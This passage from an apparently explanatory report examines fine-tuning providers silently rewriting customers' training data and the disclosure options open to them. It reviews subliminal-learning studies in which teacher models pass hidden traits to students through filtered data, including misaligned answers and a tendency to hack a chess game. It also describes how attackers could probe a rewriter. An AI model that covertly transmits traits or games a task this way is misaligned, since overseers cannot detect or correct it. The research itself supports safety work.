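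### Other explanations for the same signs

Recovering a marker doesn't prove that the provider left the example unchanged, because a rewriter could soften the threat and copy the marker exactly. A missing marker is also ambiguous, as the table shows.

| Markers in ordinary examples | Markers in sensitive examples | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Recovered | The provider used the text unchanged, or the rewriter copied the markers |
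| Recovered | Missing | The provider rewrote, removed or gave less weight to the sensitive examples, or a filter blocks the answers |
| Missing | Missing | The markers had too few copies, the settings limited memorisation, the provider rewrote everything, or it never trained the model |

Filtering is the hardest explanation to separate from rewriting, because deleting a threat removes its marker just as a complete rewrite would. In longer responses, the customer could put one marker beside the sensitive passage and another in a harmless passage. Deleting the whole response would remove both markers, while a narrow rewrite might remove only the first. But a method like Peng and colleagues', which gives harmful passages less weight in training, could have the same effect as a narrow rewrite. Nobody seems to have tested the two-marker design.

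Data that the provider mixes in can weaken performance on sensitive inputs even if the customer's examples are unchanged. If the provider adds thousands of refusals, the forum's model might refuse to label a threat that it would otherwise recognise. The markers could survive in this case, which would make rewriting a less likely cause of the lost performance.

Unknown training settings can hide markers too. A low learning rate or few passes through the data would leave a weaker trace. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, capping each example's influence raised the number of copies needed from 10 to 50 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 10 to 20 for Gemma-2-2B. When they also added random noise to protect privacy, they recovered nothing from any of the four models.

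A customer who has only the finished model can therefore gather good evidence that it wasn't trained on their sensitive examples in the usual way, but usually can't prove that someone rewrote them.

Getting better evidence requires the provider's cooperation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that vTune detects only a provider that skips fine-tuning completely. The paper presents a system called AFTUNE, in which the provider records the model's state at intervals during training and sends the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The customer can later choose parts of the training to check. Secure hardware repeats those parts and compares the results, without revealing the model's weights.

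If a provider had tampered with 10% of the records, checking a random 1% would catch it about 65% of the time. Rewriting might affect far fewer records, so the customer should instead check the data going into every training step, as Jin and colleagues recommend for detecting altered data. AFTUNE lengthened training by 18 to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 to 28% for Qwen3-14B, depending on the settings. It could reveal silent rewriting directly, but a provider that wants to hide its rewriting is unlikely to offer it.

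### Debugging and reproducing the model

When a model makes a particular mistake, its developers normally look for the training examples that caused it. If the provider has silently rewritten those examples, the customer will be checking text the model was not trained on. The forum, for instance, would find a clear threat labelled "threat" and see nothing to correct.

The usual fixes can make things worse. If the forum adds 200 more threats to the training data and the rewriter softens those too, the model may start flagging harmless comments. Another common approach is to train on each half of the data and see which half causes the problem. This could show that the threats are involved, but not what is wrong with them.

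Rewriting can also make it impossible to repeat an experiment. A customer may upload the same file twice, with the same settings and random seed, and get different models because the rewriter produced different text. The provider can reduce this variation by having the rewriter always choose the most likely next token, as *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* does. But the text can still change when the provider updates the rewriter or its instructions.

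The model that rewrote the data may also become unavailable. OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a widely available model. A provider that used such a model as its rewriter could not regenerate the same data after the model was retired, so it would need to have saved the rewritten file.

If a provider silently rewrote their data, researchers would publish a different dataset from the one that produced their results. Another team could train an open model on the published file, get a different result and wrongly blame the choice of model. A study of how violent text affects a model would be especially misleading if the provider had softened the violence before training.

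OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can run new jobs to check for such problems only until early January. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could build and store tests of their models, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

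## What the rewriting model adds to the data

A rewriter can keep the meaning of every example and still change what the customer's model learns, because the new wording comes from a model that has its own tendencies. Some of these are visible in the text, such as overusing certain phrases. Others can pass to the customer's model through text that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

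### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

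Researchers call a model that writes training data a teacher, and a model that learns from that data a student. In safety rewriting, the rewriter is the teacher and the customer's model is the student.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose the two models start with the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, which changes its own weights by Δ_S. The theorem states that

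Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves partly along with it. The reason is easiest to see if the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. The outputs then differ by about JΔ_T, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ_T, and the product of that step with Δ_T is proportional to ‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative. The choice of inputs changes J but not the sign.

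The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because real fine-tuning takes many steps and an instruction to love owls doesn't change the teacher's weights.

### The faithful-paraphrase experiment

Lists of numbers are very different from a customer's support chats. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested paraphrasing, which is much closer to safety rewriting. They started with 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase each sentence about 15 times, with a second instruction to preserve the original intent and keep its own views out.

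GPT-4o-mini then scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any that contained words linked to the animal, such as "sea" and "swim" for dolphins. GPT-5-mini then checked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted and rejected about 2% of them.

The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a rewriter with no instruction about animals. The table shows how often each model named the animal.

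| Animal | Before training | Plain rewriter | Animal-loving rewriter | Difference between rewriters, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

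The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Paraphrases from the plain rewriter also raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points and for elephants by 2.8. Gisler and colleagues suspect these increases are a side effect of the dataset or the training.

Even text hostile to the animal transmitted the preference. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", the student's preference for dolphins was 18.1 points higher than with the plain rewriter. For eagles the difference was 12.8 points. Plain paraphrases of the same hostile sentences had no significant effect, so training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the result. The animal-loving rewriter occasionally softened a sentence, for example by changing "competing violently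 for mates" to "passionately vying for mates". But the researchers found only nine such cases among the paraphrases they checked, which was 0.3% of those about dolphins and 0.1% of those about eagles.

The experiment used one model as both teacher and student, and tested only animal preferences. The researchers read the paraphrases that the second judge had rejected, but no person checked the fidelity of the full set. Some of the rejected paraphrases began "Sure! Here is a faithful paraphrase", which the first judge should have caught. The intervals in the table may be too narrow, because they reflect differences between questions but not between training runs.

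The animal-loving model's instructions also told it to fill its answers with that love. A safety rewriter gets a similar instruction about caution. If caution can pass through rewritten text in the same way, the heating company's model might become reluctant to answer harmless questions about gas. Gisler and colleagues did not test this.

### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, replicated the paraphrase effect with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which picked up a preference for tigers from paraphrases of the Alpaca dataset. They also offered an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. For a model with an instruction to love cats, they calculated

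v = average over prompts of [h(cat instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)]

where h is the model's internal activity. The vector *v* is therefore the average change that the instruction causes.

Adding *v* shifts many of the model's choices, including those between equally suitable words or numbers. A filter removes the visible references to cats but leaves these small shifts. The student learns to reproduce them by acquiring a similar vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

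Blank and colleagues tested this mainly with lists of numbers. When they removed *v* from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student barely acquired the preference. When they added *v* to a model that had no cat instruction, its numbers transmitted the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed more than half the effect. The same kind of vector also accounted for much of the effect with paraphrases.

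The explanation helps predict which traits will pass to a student. In tests of 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector never made the model name four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of those four preferences passed.

A single vector doesn't explain everything, though. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a model to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector the researchers found reached 48.8%.

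### How closely related the models must be

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Blank and colleagues found that training on numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats raised another copy's preference for them from 2.0% to 67.7%. The same numbers barely raised it in Qwen2.5 models of other sizes, where the change ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 points. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences could pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because the two started from the same weights, but did not pass reliably between either of them and GPT-4.1 mini or nano.

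A trait can pass from one model to another through training data even if the models don't share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models under a wide range of settings and counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more than any control model did. This happened in 97% of runs between copies of the same Pythia model, with a median rise of 35.3 points. It happened in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, and the median rise in those runs was 2.5 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

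The rewriting model may also pass on its preferences through ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have passed preferences between model families through filtered answers to everyday instructions. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and people and language models could often spot these traces by reading the text. So using a rewriter from another family makes hidden transmission less likely, but the rewriter can still leave hints in the text.

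This creates a conflict for the provider, because a rewriter close to the base model shifts the data least, but the evidence for hidden transmission is strongest when the two are the same model. A larger model from the same family, as in SynthSelf, may be a reasonable compromise. The tests across Qwen2.5 sizes support this, though they covered only one preference and used only numbers.

A rewriter closely related to the customer's base model is risky only if it differs from that model in some unwanted way. An unaltered copy given a neutral instruction has little to pass on that the customer's model doesn't already have. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter is more worrying because its refusals have been removed. If a provider made such a rewriter from the customer's own base model, harmless-looking rewrites might make the customer's model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Halloran and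 Bhatt's safety results can't settle whether this happens, because some harmful content may also have survived the rewriting.

### Traits that matter for safety

Cloud and colleagues also made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then had it write reasoning for school maths problems. They discarded solutions with wrong answers and any that a judge found suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. When asked neutral questions, a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder. Students of well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

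Paraphrasing can have a similar effect. In December 2025, another group had a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct paraphrase Alpaca responses, then removed the paraphrases that a judge scored as misaligned. In the student model trained on the rest, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.5%. This experiment is the closest to testing a faulty safety rewriter, but the filter didn't check whether the paraphrases were faithful to the originals, so some bad advice may have remained in the data.

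Dubiński and colleagues passed a tendency to cheat at chess from a teacher model to a student model by training the student on lists of numbers from the teacher. The student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes after this training, up from 10.9% before. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text alone.

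These experiments show that a provider who compares each rewrite with its original can still miss a harmful trait, because a faithful paraphrase can carry it. They don't show how often a normal, well-tested rewriter would pass on something harmful, because in all of them the researchers gave the teacher its fault on purpose.

### A uniform style

The rewriter's style is easier to see. A forum's comments or a company's job notes come from many people, and a single rewriter can make them all sound alike. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews research showing that training a language model to be an assistant also narrows the range of what it writes. One study it covers traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to the human preference data used in that training.

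Small changes to a rewriter's instructions can also affect its vocabulary. In the paraphrases by Gisler and colleagues, the word "countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving rewriter's data and once in the plain rewriter's. This is an extreme example, because they were looking for the words whose counts differed most, but a fidelity judge reading one sentence at a time would have no reason to object to the word.

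A provider could check how much individual style survives rewriting. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models rewrite abstracts and a classifier then predicts each author's native language. The model that rewrites an abstract never classifies it. For the heating company, the provider could train a classifier to identify which engineer wrote each note, then measure how much its accuracy drops on the rewritten notes.

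One remedy is to use several rewriters. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which trains models to restore a person's own style, uses paraphrases from three model families because a single family could bias the training towards its own patterns. Several rewriters might also dilute any one model's hidden traits, but the provider would have more models to test, and the data could move further from the base model's style. Another remedy is to show the rewriter some of the author's own writing. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses this approach to make a model's text sound more like a particular user.

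### Testing and recording the rewriter

Gisler and colleagues suggest evaluating the model that generates the data, since inspecting the data isn't enough. The provider should test the rewriter with the exact instructions it will use, because in their experiment the trait came from the instructions. The provider could ask the rewriter neutral questions, harmful questions and harmless questions that sound dangerous, and compare the answers with the base model's.

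Such a test can miss things. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could transmit them to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher can also produce a different trait in the student, which a test for the original trait alone would miss. The provider should therefore test the finished model too, and include open-ended questions. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained didn't name the target animal when asked for their favourite, but mentioned it when answering everyday questions.

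The provider could also examine the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from a student's adapter, without the training data. A customer who can download the adapter could in principle try this too.

Rewriting fewer examples should help limit what the rewriting model passes on. Feng and colleagues found that 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats barely affected student models with larger adapters, while 500,000 lists strongly affected every student. Repeating a small set many times had less effect than adding new examples. The training method mattered just as much. With 25,800 lists, students named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest adapter. This is a practical concern because many fine-tuning services train adapters.

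These datasets came entirely from the teacher, so the results don't show how much a few hundred rewrites would matter among thousands of the customer's own examples. A small number may also be enough when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as in the 2026 version of SDFT. In a similar setup, Tang and colleagues used only a few hundred texts and got about 90% of the transfer they saw with 20,000.

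The log entry for each rewritten example should record the rewriter's version, instructions, base model and any further training. A product name isn't enough, because models with similar names can have different starting points. Cloud and colleagues learned from an interview with an OpenAI developer that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shared a starting point, but that GPT-4.1 mini and nano did not. If a provider later finds a fault in a rewriter, it can use these records to identify which customers' models to retest.

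## Telling customers and obtaining consent

A provider that logs every change it makes to a customer's data could send the customer the log. It may have reasons not to, the strongest of which involve attackers.

### The case for silence

If a provider shows customers which examples it changed, someone who wants a model without safeguards could upload a harmful file, reword the changed examples and try again until the rewriter leaves them alone. Anthropic made a similar argument for hiding limits on its model Claude Fable 5. In an explanation quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it could release the model quickly with "very few false positives". By the same reasoning,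 a provider that rewrites silently might need to change fewer honest customers' examples.

Customers may not want the detail either. Many pay for a managed service so they don't have to think about training. A small business that uploads 3,000 chats may have nobody with time to review the edits, and a notice could worry its staff without giving them anything useful to do.

Providers make many other training choices for their customers. According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference, a customer can leave the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data on "auto". Any of these can affect the finished model, and few customers expect the provider to explain them. A provider could reasonably see rewriting as one more technical decision that it is better placed than the customer to make.

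### The case against silence

The customer is accountable for what its model does. If the heating company's model gives a householder bad advice, the householder will complain to the company, which may also be legally responsible. The company will struggle to explain the advice if it doesn't know the model was trained to give it.

A customer can't correct a change it doesn't know about. One of its engineers might see in seconds that a rewrite has dropped an essential check, but the provider's staff might never notice. A provider that rewrites data silently therefore loses the help of the people who know the data best, and the customer may spend weeks debugging text that the model never saw.

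The customer may also pay for training on text it didn't write. If the provider charges by the token and the rewriter lengthens the average response from 80 tokens to 120, the customer pays 50% more to train on the responses, and the extra words may be warnings it doesn't want.

Safety rewriting is not much like other training choices, such as the learning rate. A customer who leaves the learning rate on "auto" knows that the setting exists and can change it. The learning rate also applies to every example alike, whereas a rewriter picks out certain examples and changes what the model learns from them. Peng and colleagues' method of giving harmful passages less weight falls between the two. A sensible rule would require providers to disclose any step that treats examples differently because of their content, which would include rewriting, removal and weighting, but not the learning rate.

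If customers don't want the detail, the provider can send a short notice with a link to the full list of changes.

### What attackers would learn

The security argument is strongest for the detection rules. An attacker who knew which classifier a provider used, and what score triggered a rewrite, could look for ways past it, such as the false claims of harmlessness that Peng and colleagues tested, before uploading anything. The provider has good reason to keep these details and the rewriter's exact instructions secret.

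Hiding the existence of rewriting achieves much less, because it is more likely to mislead honest customers than attackers. An attacker will test the finished model. At the rates Halloran and Bhatt measured for Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who sent 50 harmful requests would expect about 36 harmful answers but would get about 17 if the provider had rewritten the data, which would be a strong hint that something had interfered with the training. An honest customer has no reason to run this test, and would need a careful comparison to notice that a few threats had become harder to recognise.

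Rewriting the data without telling customers slows an attacker, since training and testing a model takes longer than reading a notice. But if the provider is confident that a file is an attack, the provider can reject the job. Rewriting the file would give the attacker a model that may still answer many harmful requests.

Telling customers which examples changed is the difficult part, because attackers can use that information too. Even a count of the changed examples can reveal which ones they are. If the rewriter changes one example in a file of 1,000, an attacker can find it in ten jobs by uploading half the file, checking the count, and repeatedly halving whichever part contains the changed example. The provider can make this harder by charging for each job, limiting the number of jobs, or showing full details only to customers it has vetted.

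Providers already reveal some of this information when they reject a file. Ayala's error message from Microsoft listed the type of harm and a count, "violence (70)", followed by a field for the line numbers of some examples. If a provider can safely tell a customer that 70 examples were too violent to train on, it could probably also report that it had rewritten 70.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

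The closest precedent involves a finished model rather than fine-tuning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of the safeguard, whose methods included changing the user's prompt, adding steering vectors and using small sets of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

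Users could learn about the safeguard from one paragraph in a 319-page document. Nothing in a conversation showed that it was active, so a user could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Although Anthropic argued for invisible safeguards, it had published this one's existence, subject and methods, and hid only the individual cases.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the safeguard with a visible one. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version.

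That warning supports part of the case for silence, since making a safeguard visible can make things worse for honest users. However, users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic's low figure for the hidden version would have depended largely on its own checks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two ways of handling flagged requests. In the apps, a less capable model answers, and the user sees which model it was. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason and a category. They can choose to have the weaker model answer instead, and the response then records the switch. A fine-tuning provider could copy the arrangement for developers by rejecting flagged data by default and rewriting it only for customers who choose that option.

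Anthropic also reports how much its visible safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and is for vetted partners. On a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, because 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a refusal and continued with the weaker model. A provider could publish a similar comparison between a model trained on the original data and one trained on the rewritten data.

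### Image prompts

OpenAI openly rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3, the image model it released in 2023. It said in its documentation that it did this for safety and to add detail, which usually led to better images. It returned the rewritten prompt with the image in a field called "revised_prompt", which still appears in its *Images* reference. Microsoft applied the same kind of rewriting to every DALL-E 3 request on its own service. The safety rewriting was meant to reduce requests for copyrighted characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful or violent images.

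Developers using DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API could read the rewritten prompts, but they had never agreed to the rewriting and couldn't turn it off. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted a simpler picture added "Do not revise my prompt", but the system revised it anyway. In another thread, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a developer shared a sentence that OpenAI's documentation suggested for reducing the changes, and said it had worked pretty well. Developers could check whether this workaround had succeeded by reading the new prompt.

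ChatGPT users had a different experience of the same model. ChatGPT could quietly rewrite a prompt that seemed to break the rules by accident, and The Decoder called this "essentially a stealth moderation system".

Google's Gemini app had a more public failure in February 2024. Google had adjusted its image feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players. The app then showed historical figures as the wrong race. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports the criticism that followed, including from Elon Musk.

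Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and apologised. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains that the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan calls the adjustment "tuning" and doesn't confirm some people's suspicion that the app added words to users' prompts. Either way, a rule that made sense for most requests gave wrong results to people who needed something specific. A safety rewriter could fail the forum in the same way, but its mistakes would be much harder to see than a wrong picture.

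### YouTube's enhancements and ChatGPT's switching

In 2025 YouTube altered some of its short videos, known as Shorts, without notifying their creators or giving them a way to switch the processing off, according to Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025). *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people's videos* (Germain, 2025) describes how the musician Rick Beato noticed that his face didn't look right. PPC Land reports that complaints went back to at least June. On 20 August a YouTube representative said the company was running an experiment to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity" in certain videos.

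YouTube then promised an opt-out. *Video & audio quality enhancements* now describes the processing and the separate settings creators have for picture and sound. The enhancements are on unless the creator turns them off, and changing the settings doesn't affect videos already uploaded. An opt-out like this would help a fine-tuning customer even less, because turning off rewriting for future jobs wouldn't repair a model already in use. Unlike Beato, who could see the change by watching his own video, a customer also never sees the rewritten examples.

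ChatGPT's safety routing changed which model answered the user. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system could temporarily pass a message to another model designed to handle it with more care when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had announced a narrower version for moments of "acute distress".

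TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports paying subscribers' complaints that they couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened. A month later, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that 65 to 80% fewer responses fell short of OpenAI's standards after an update to the default model. This substantial safety benefit came from improving a model that users knew they were talking to, so it isn't evidence that hidden switching improves safety. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though many of the subscribers who complained had wanted to keep it.

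A provider should at least answer honestly when a customer asks, but this only helps customers who already suspect that something has changed.

### Monitoring data that customers hold

A later dispute at Anthropic led to a much better arrangement. With Fable 5, the company began keeping customers' traffic for 30 days to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Customers whose contracts ruled out storage had to turn on data retention themselves before they could use the model. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains this step for a later version. These customers knew about the change and it needed their consent, but their only alternative was to go without the model.

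Many businesses in regulated industries objected. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff review them. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are each optional. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

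Monitoring itself is still compulsory, as The Stack points out. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases, so there is little experience with it yet. OpenAI had announced a similar policy in August.

The announcement names broad types of misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen passwords, without giving the detection rules. The security argument supports roughly this division between what to disclose and what to withhold. A fine-tuning provider could likewise disclose its changes while withholding its detection rules, by saving the original and rewritten examples in the customer's own storage. The provider could then also delete its copies soon after training without destroying the evidence of what it changed.

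Large companies strongly influenced this design, and the customers Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the 100 largest American firms. A forum run by five people can't negotiate the way those companies can, so it depends much more on what the provider offers by default.

### Six ways to tell the customer

| Design | What the customer learns | Cost to the provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
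| General clause in the terms | Rewriting may happen | Almost none | The customer can't tell whether it happened, so it is still silent |
| Notice for each job | The provider changed this file | One line in the job log | The customer can't find or judge the changes |
| Count of changed examples | How much changed and, if broken down by class, where | A log that records each example's class | A small count can hide serious errors, and attackers can use it for probing |
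| Full comparison of old and new text | Every change | Secure storage and more questions from customers | It reveals most to attackers, and comes too late if training has finished |
| Approval before training | Every change, in time to correct it | Delays and staff to handle disputes | Customers may approve without reading |
| Choice between rewriting and rejection | That the original file won't pass, and what the options are | Some customers will leave | The choice means little if the customer can't see the rewrites |

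The Fable 5 episode suggests that customers won't see a general clause as enough, even when it describes the methods and estimates how many people they affect. A provider might still be tempted to rely on one alone because it is so easy to add.

A notice without details can waste a lot of the customer's time. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer cut a dataset from 120 examples to 15 before the service would accept it. Others could find the offending examples only by trial and error. A customer told that the provider had changed "some examples" would also not know which ones, although the job would go ahead.

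The provider should report the number of changed examples in each class, because it could truthfully say that it changed 1% of the forum's file when it had softened half the threats. It should also report how many examples it removed or added, and give the exact wording of any text it added to prompts, such as an inoculation prompt.

A full comparison is the only one of these records that lets the customer find a wrong rewrite. The time needed to check it depends on how many examples the provider changes. At 30 seconds for each pair, someone could read 50 changes in 25 minutes. If the method rewrites every example, as Halloran and Bhatt's does, a file of 5,000 would take almost 42 hours, and the customer would have to rely on a sample.

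Approval can also take far longer than training. One customer's post, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, includes the log of a 2026 job in which OpenAI checked the files in about ten seconds and trained the model in 47 minutes. Waiting a day for someone to approve the data would make that job many times slower, and a company that retrains automatically every night may have nobody available to approve it.

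The provider can avoid most of this delay by asking the customer, when they create the job, how to handle flagged examples. One setting could offer four choices: stop the job, remove the examples, rewrite them and wait for approval, or rewrite them and continue. Stopping would be the safest default because a customer who overlooks the setting would get an explanation instead of an altered model. Whatever the customer chooses, the provider should supply the number of flagged examples in each class and a downloadable comparison of the data before and after any changes.

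Customers whose tasks depend on harmful text, exact wording or precise numbers, such as a clinic or a team building a threat classifier, need to approve the rewrites before every training run. For a company that wants friendlier support replies, rewriting the data and training without waiting for approval is probably fine, as long as someone reads the changes before the model goes live.

### A notice for one job

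The heating company might receive this notice after the provider has prepared its data but before training starts:

> Your fine-tuning job is waiting for your decision, and we have not started training. You uploaded 4,000 support chats, and we set aside 400 for testing without changing them. Of the other 3,600, we rewrote 45 and removed 12 because they explained how to bypass gas safety devices. We rewrote 36 and removed 9 of the 180 chats about gas supply faults, and rewrote 9 and removed 3 of the remaining 3,420. We removed a chat only if its rewrite failed our checks, and we did not add any chats or any text to your prompts. For example, one chat said, "The flame sensor is probably dirty. If you need heat tonight, you can bypass the gas safety valve." We changed the second sentence to "Turn the boiler off and call a gas engineer." You can download all 57 chats with the original and new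 text side by side. The download includes the name and version of the model that rewrote your data, but not our detection rules, because people could use them to get around our checks. We will delete our copy of the download after 90 days, or sooner if you ask. You can choose to (1) train on the data with our changes; (2) correct our rewrites or send your own, which we will check again before training; (3) leave out all 57 chats and train on the rest; (4) ask us to use your original text, explaining who will use the model and why they need this information, and a member of our staff will reply within two working days; or (5) cancel the job free of charge. If we do not hear from you within seven days, we will cancel the job, also free of charge. After training, we will test the model on the 400 chats we set aside and send you the results for each type of chat.

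The breakdown matters in this case because the provider changed or removed only 1.6% of the chats overall, but a quarter of those about gas supply faults. If qualified engineers will use the model, the company can see that the rewrites have taken out information the engineers may need, and choose the fourth option.

Free cancellation lets attackers probe the rewriter without paying, by uploading a file, reading the notice, cancelling and trying again. The provider could limit free cancellations to a few each month and have someone review any account that keeps uploading slightly different versions of the same harmful text. Either measure would affect few honest customers.

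The provider should also tell customers if it later finds a fault in the rewriter. If the rewriter had sometimes changed "do not relight the boiler" to "relight the boiler", the heating company would need to know which of its chats had the error and whether the model was still safe to use, and it would need the model retrained for free. A provider that had never disclosed the rewriting would have to explain both the mistake and the secrecy, which might tempt it to say nothing while the model was still advising householders.

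## What contracts, privacy law and the EU AI Act require

A provider that silently rewrites a customer's data may be breaching its contract and, in some cases, the law. The main EU and US laws don't mention safety rewriting, so whether it is legal depends on how broader rules about instructions, accuracy and honesty apply.

### Who owns the data and the tuned model

Customers normally keep their rights in the data they upload. Under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, since replaced by a newer version, the customer keeps ownership of its input and owns the output. OpenAI's January 2026 privacy commitments repeat this. AWS gets no rights in a customer's content except to use it to provide the services.

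Customers' rights in the tuned model are more limited. OpenAI promises that custom models are "yours alone to use", which gives the customer exclusive use but not necessarily ownership. According to a user's copy in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google's terms in 2024 said that only the customer could use a tuned Google model, even after the contract ended, but that Google owned the intellectual property in it.

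Owning the data gives a customer little control over training. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, argues that ownership matters less than what a supplier's system may learn from the data. Brown worries about suppliers using one customer's knowledge to improve a product for everyone. In silent rewriting, the provider instead stops the customer's own model from learning what the customer wants it to learn, but an ownership clause helps just as little.

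### Whether the provider may alter the data

The table compares what three providers' terms allow them to do with customer data and how those terms deal with alteration.

| Provider | Permitted uses of customer data | Terms on alteration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Providing the services, obeying the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse | It will notify the customer of a security breach that alters personal data |
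| AWS | Maintaining or providing the services and obeying the law | It does not guarantee that content won't be "lost or altered" |
| Google Cloud | Providing, securing and monitoring the services, and following the customer's settings and agreed written instructions | It will take measures to protect data against accidental or unlawful alteration |

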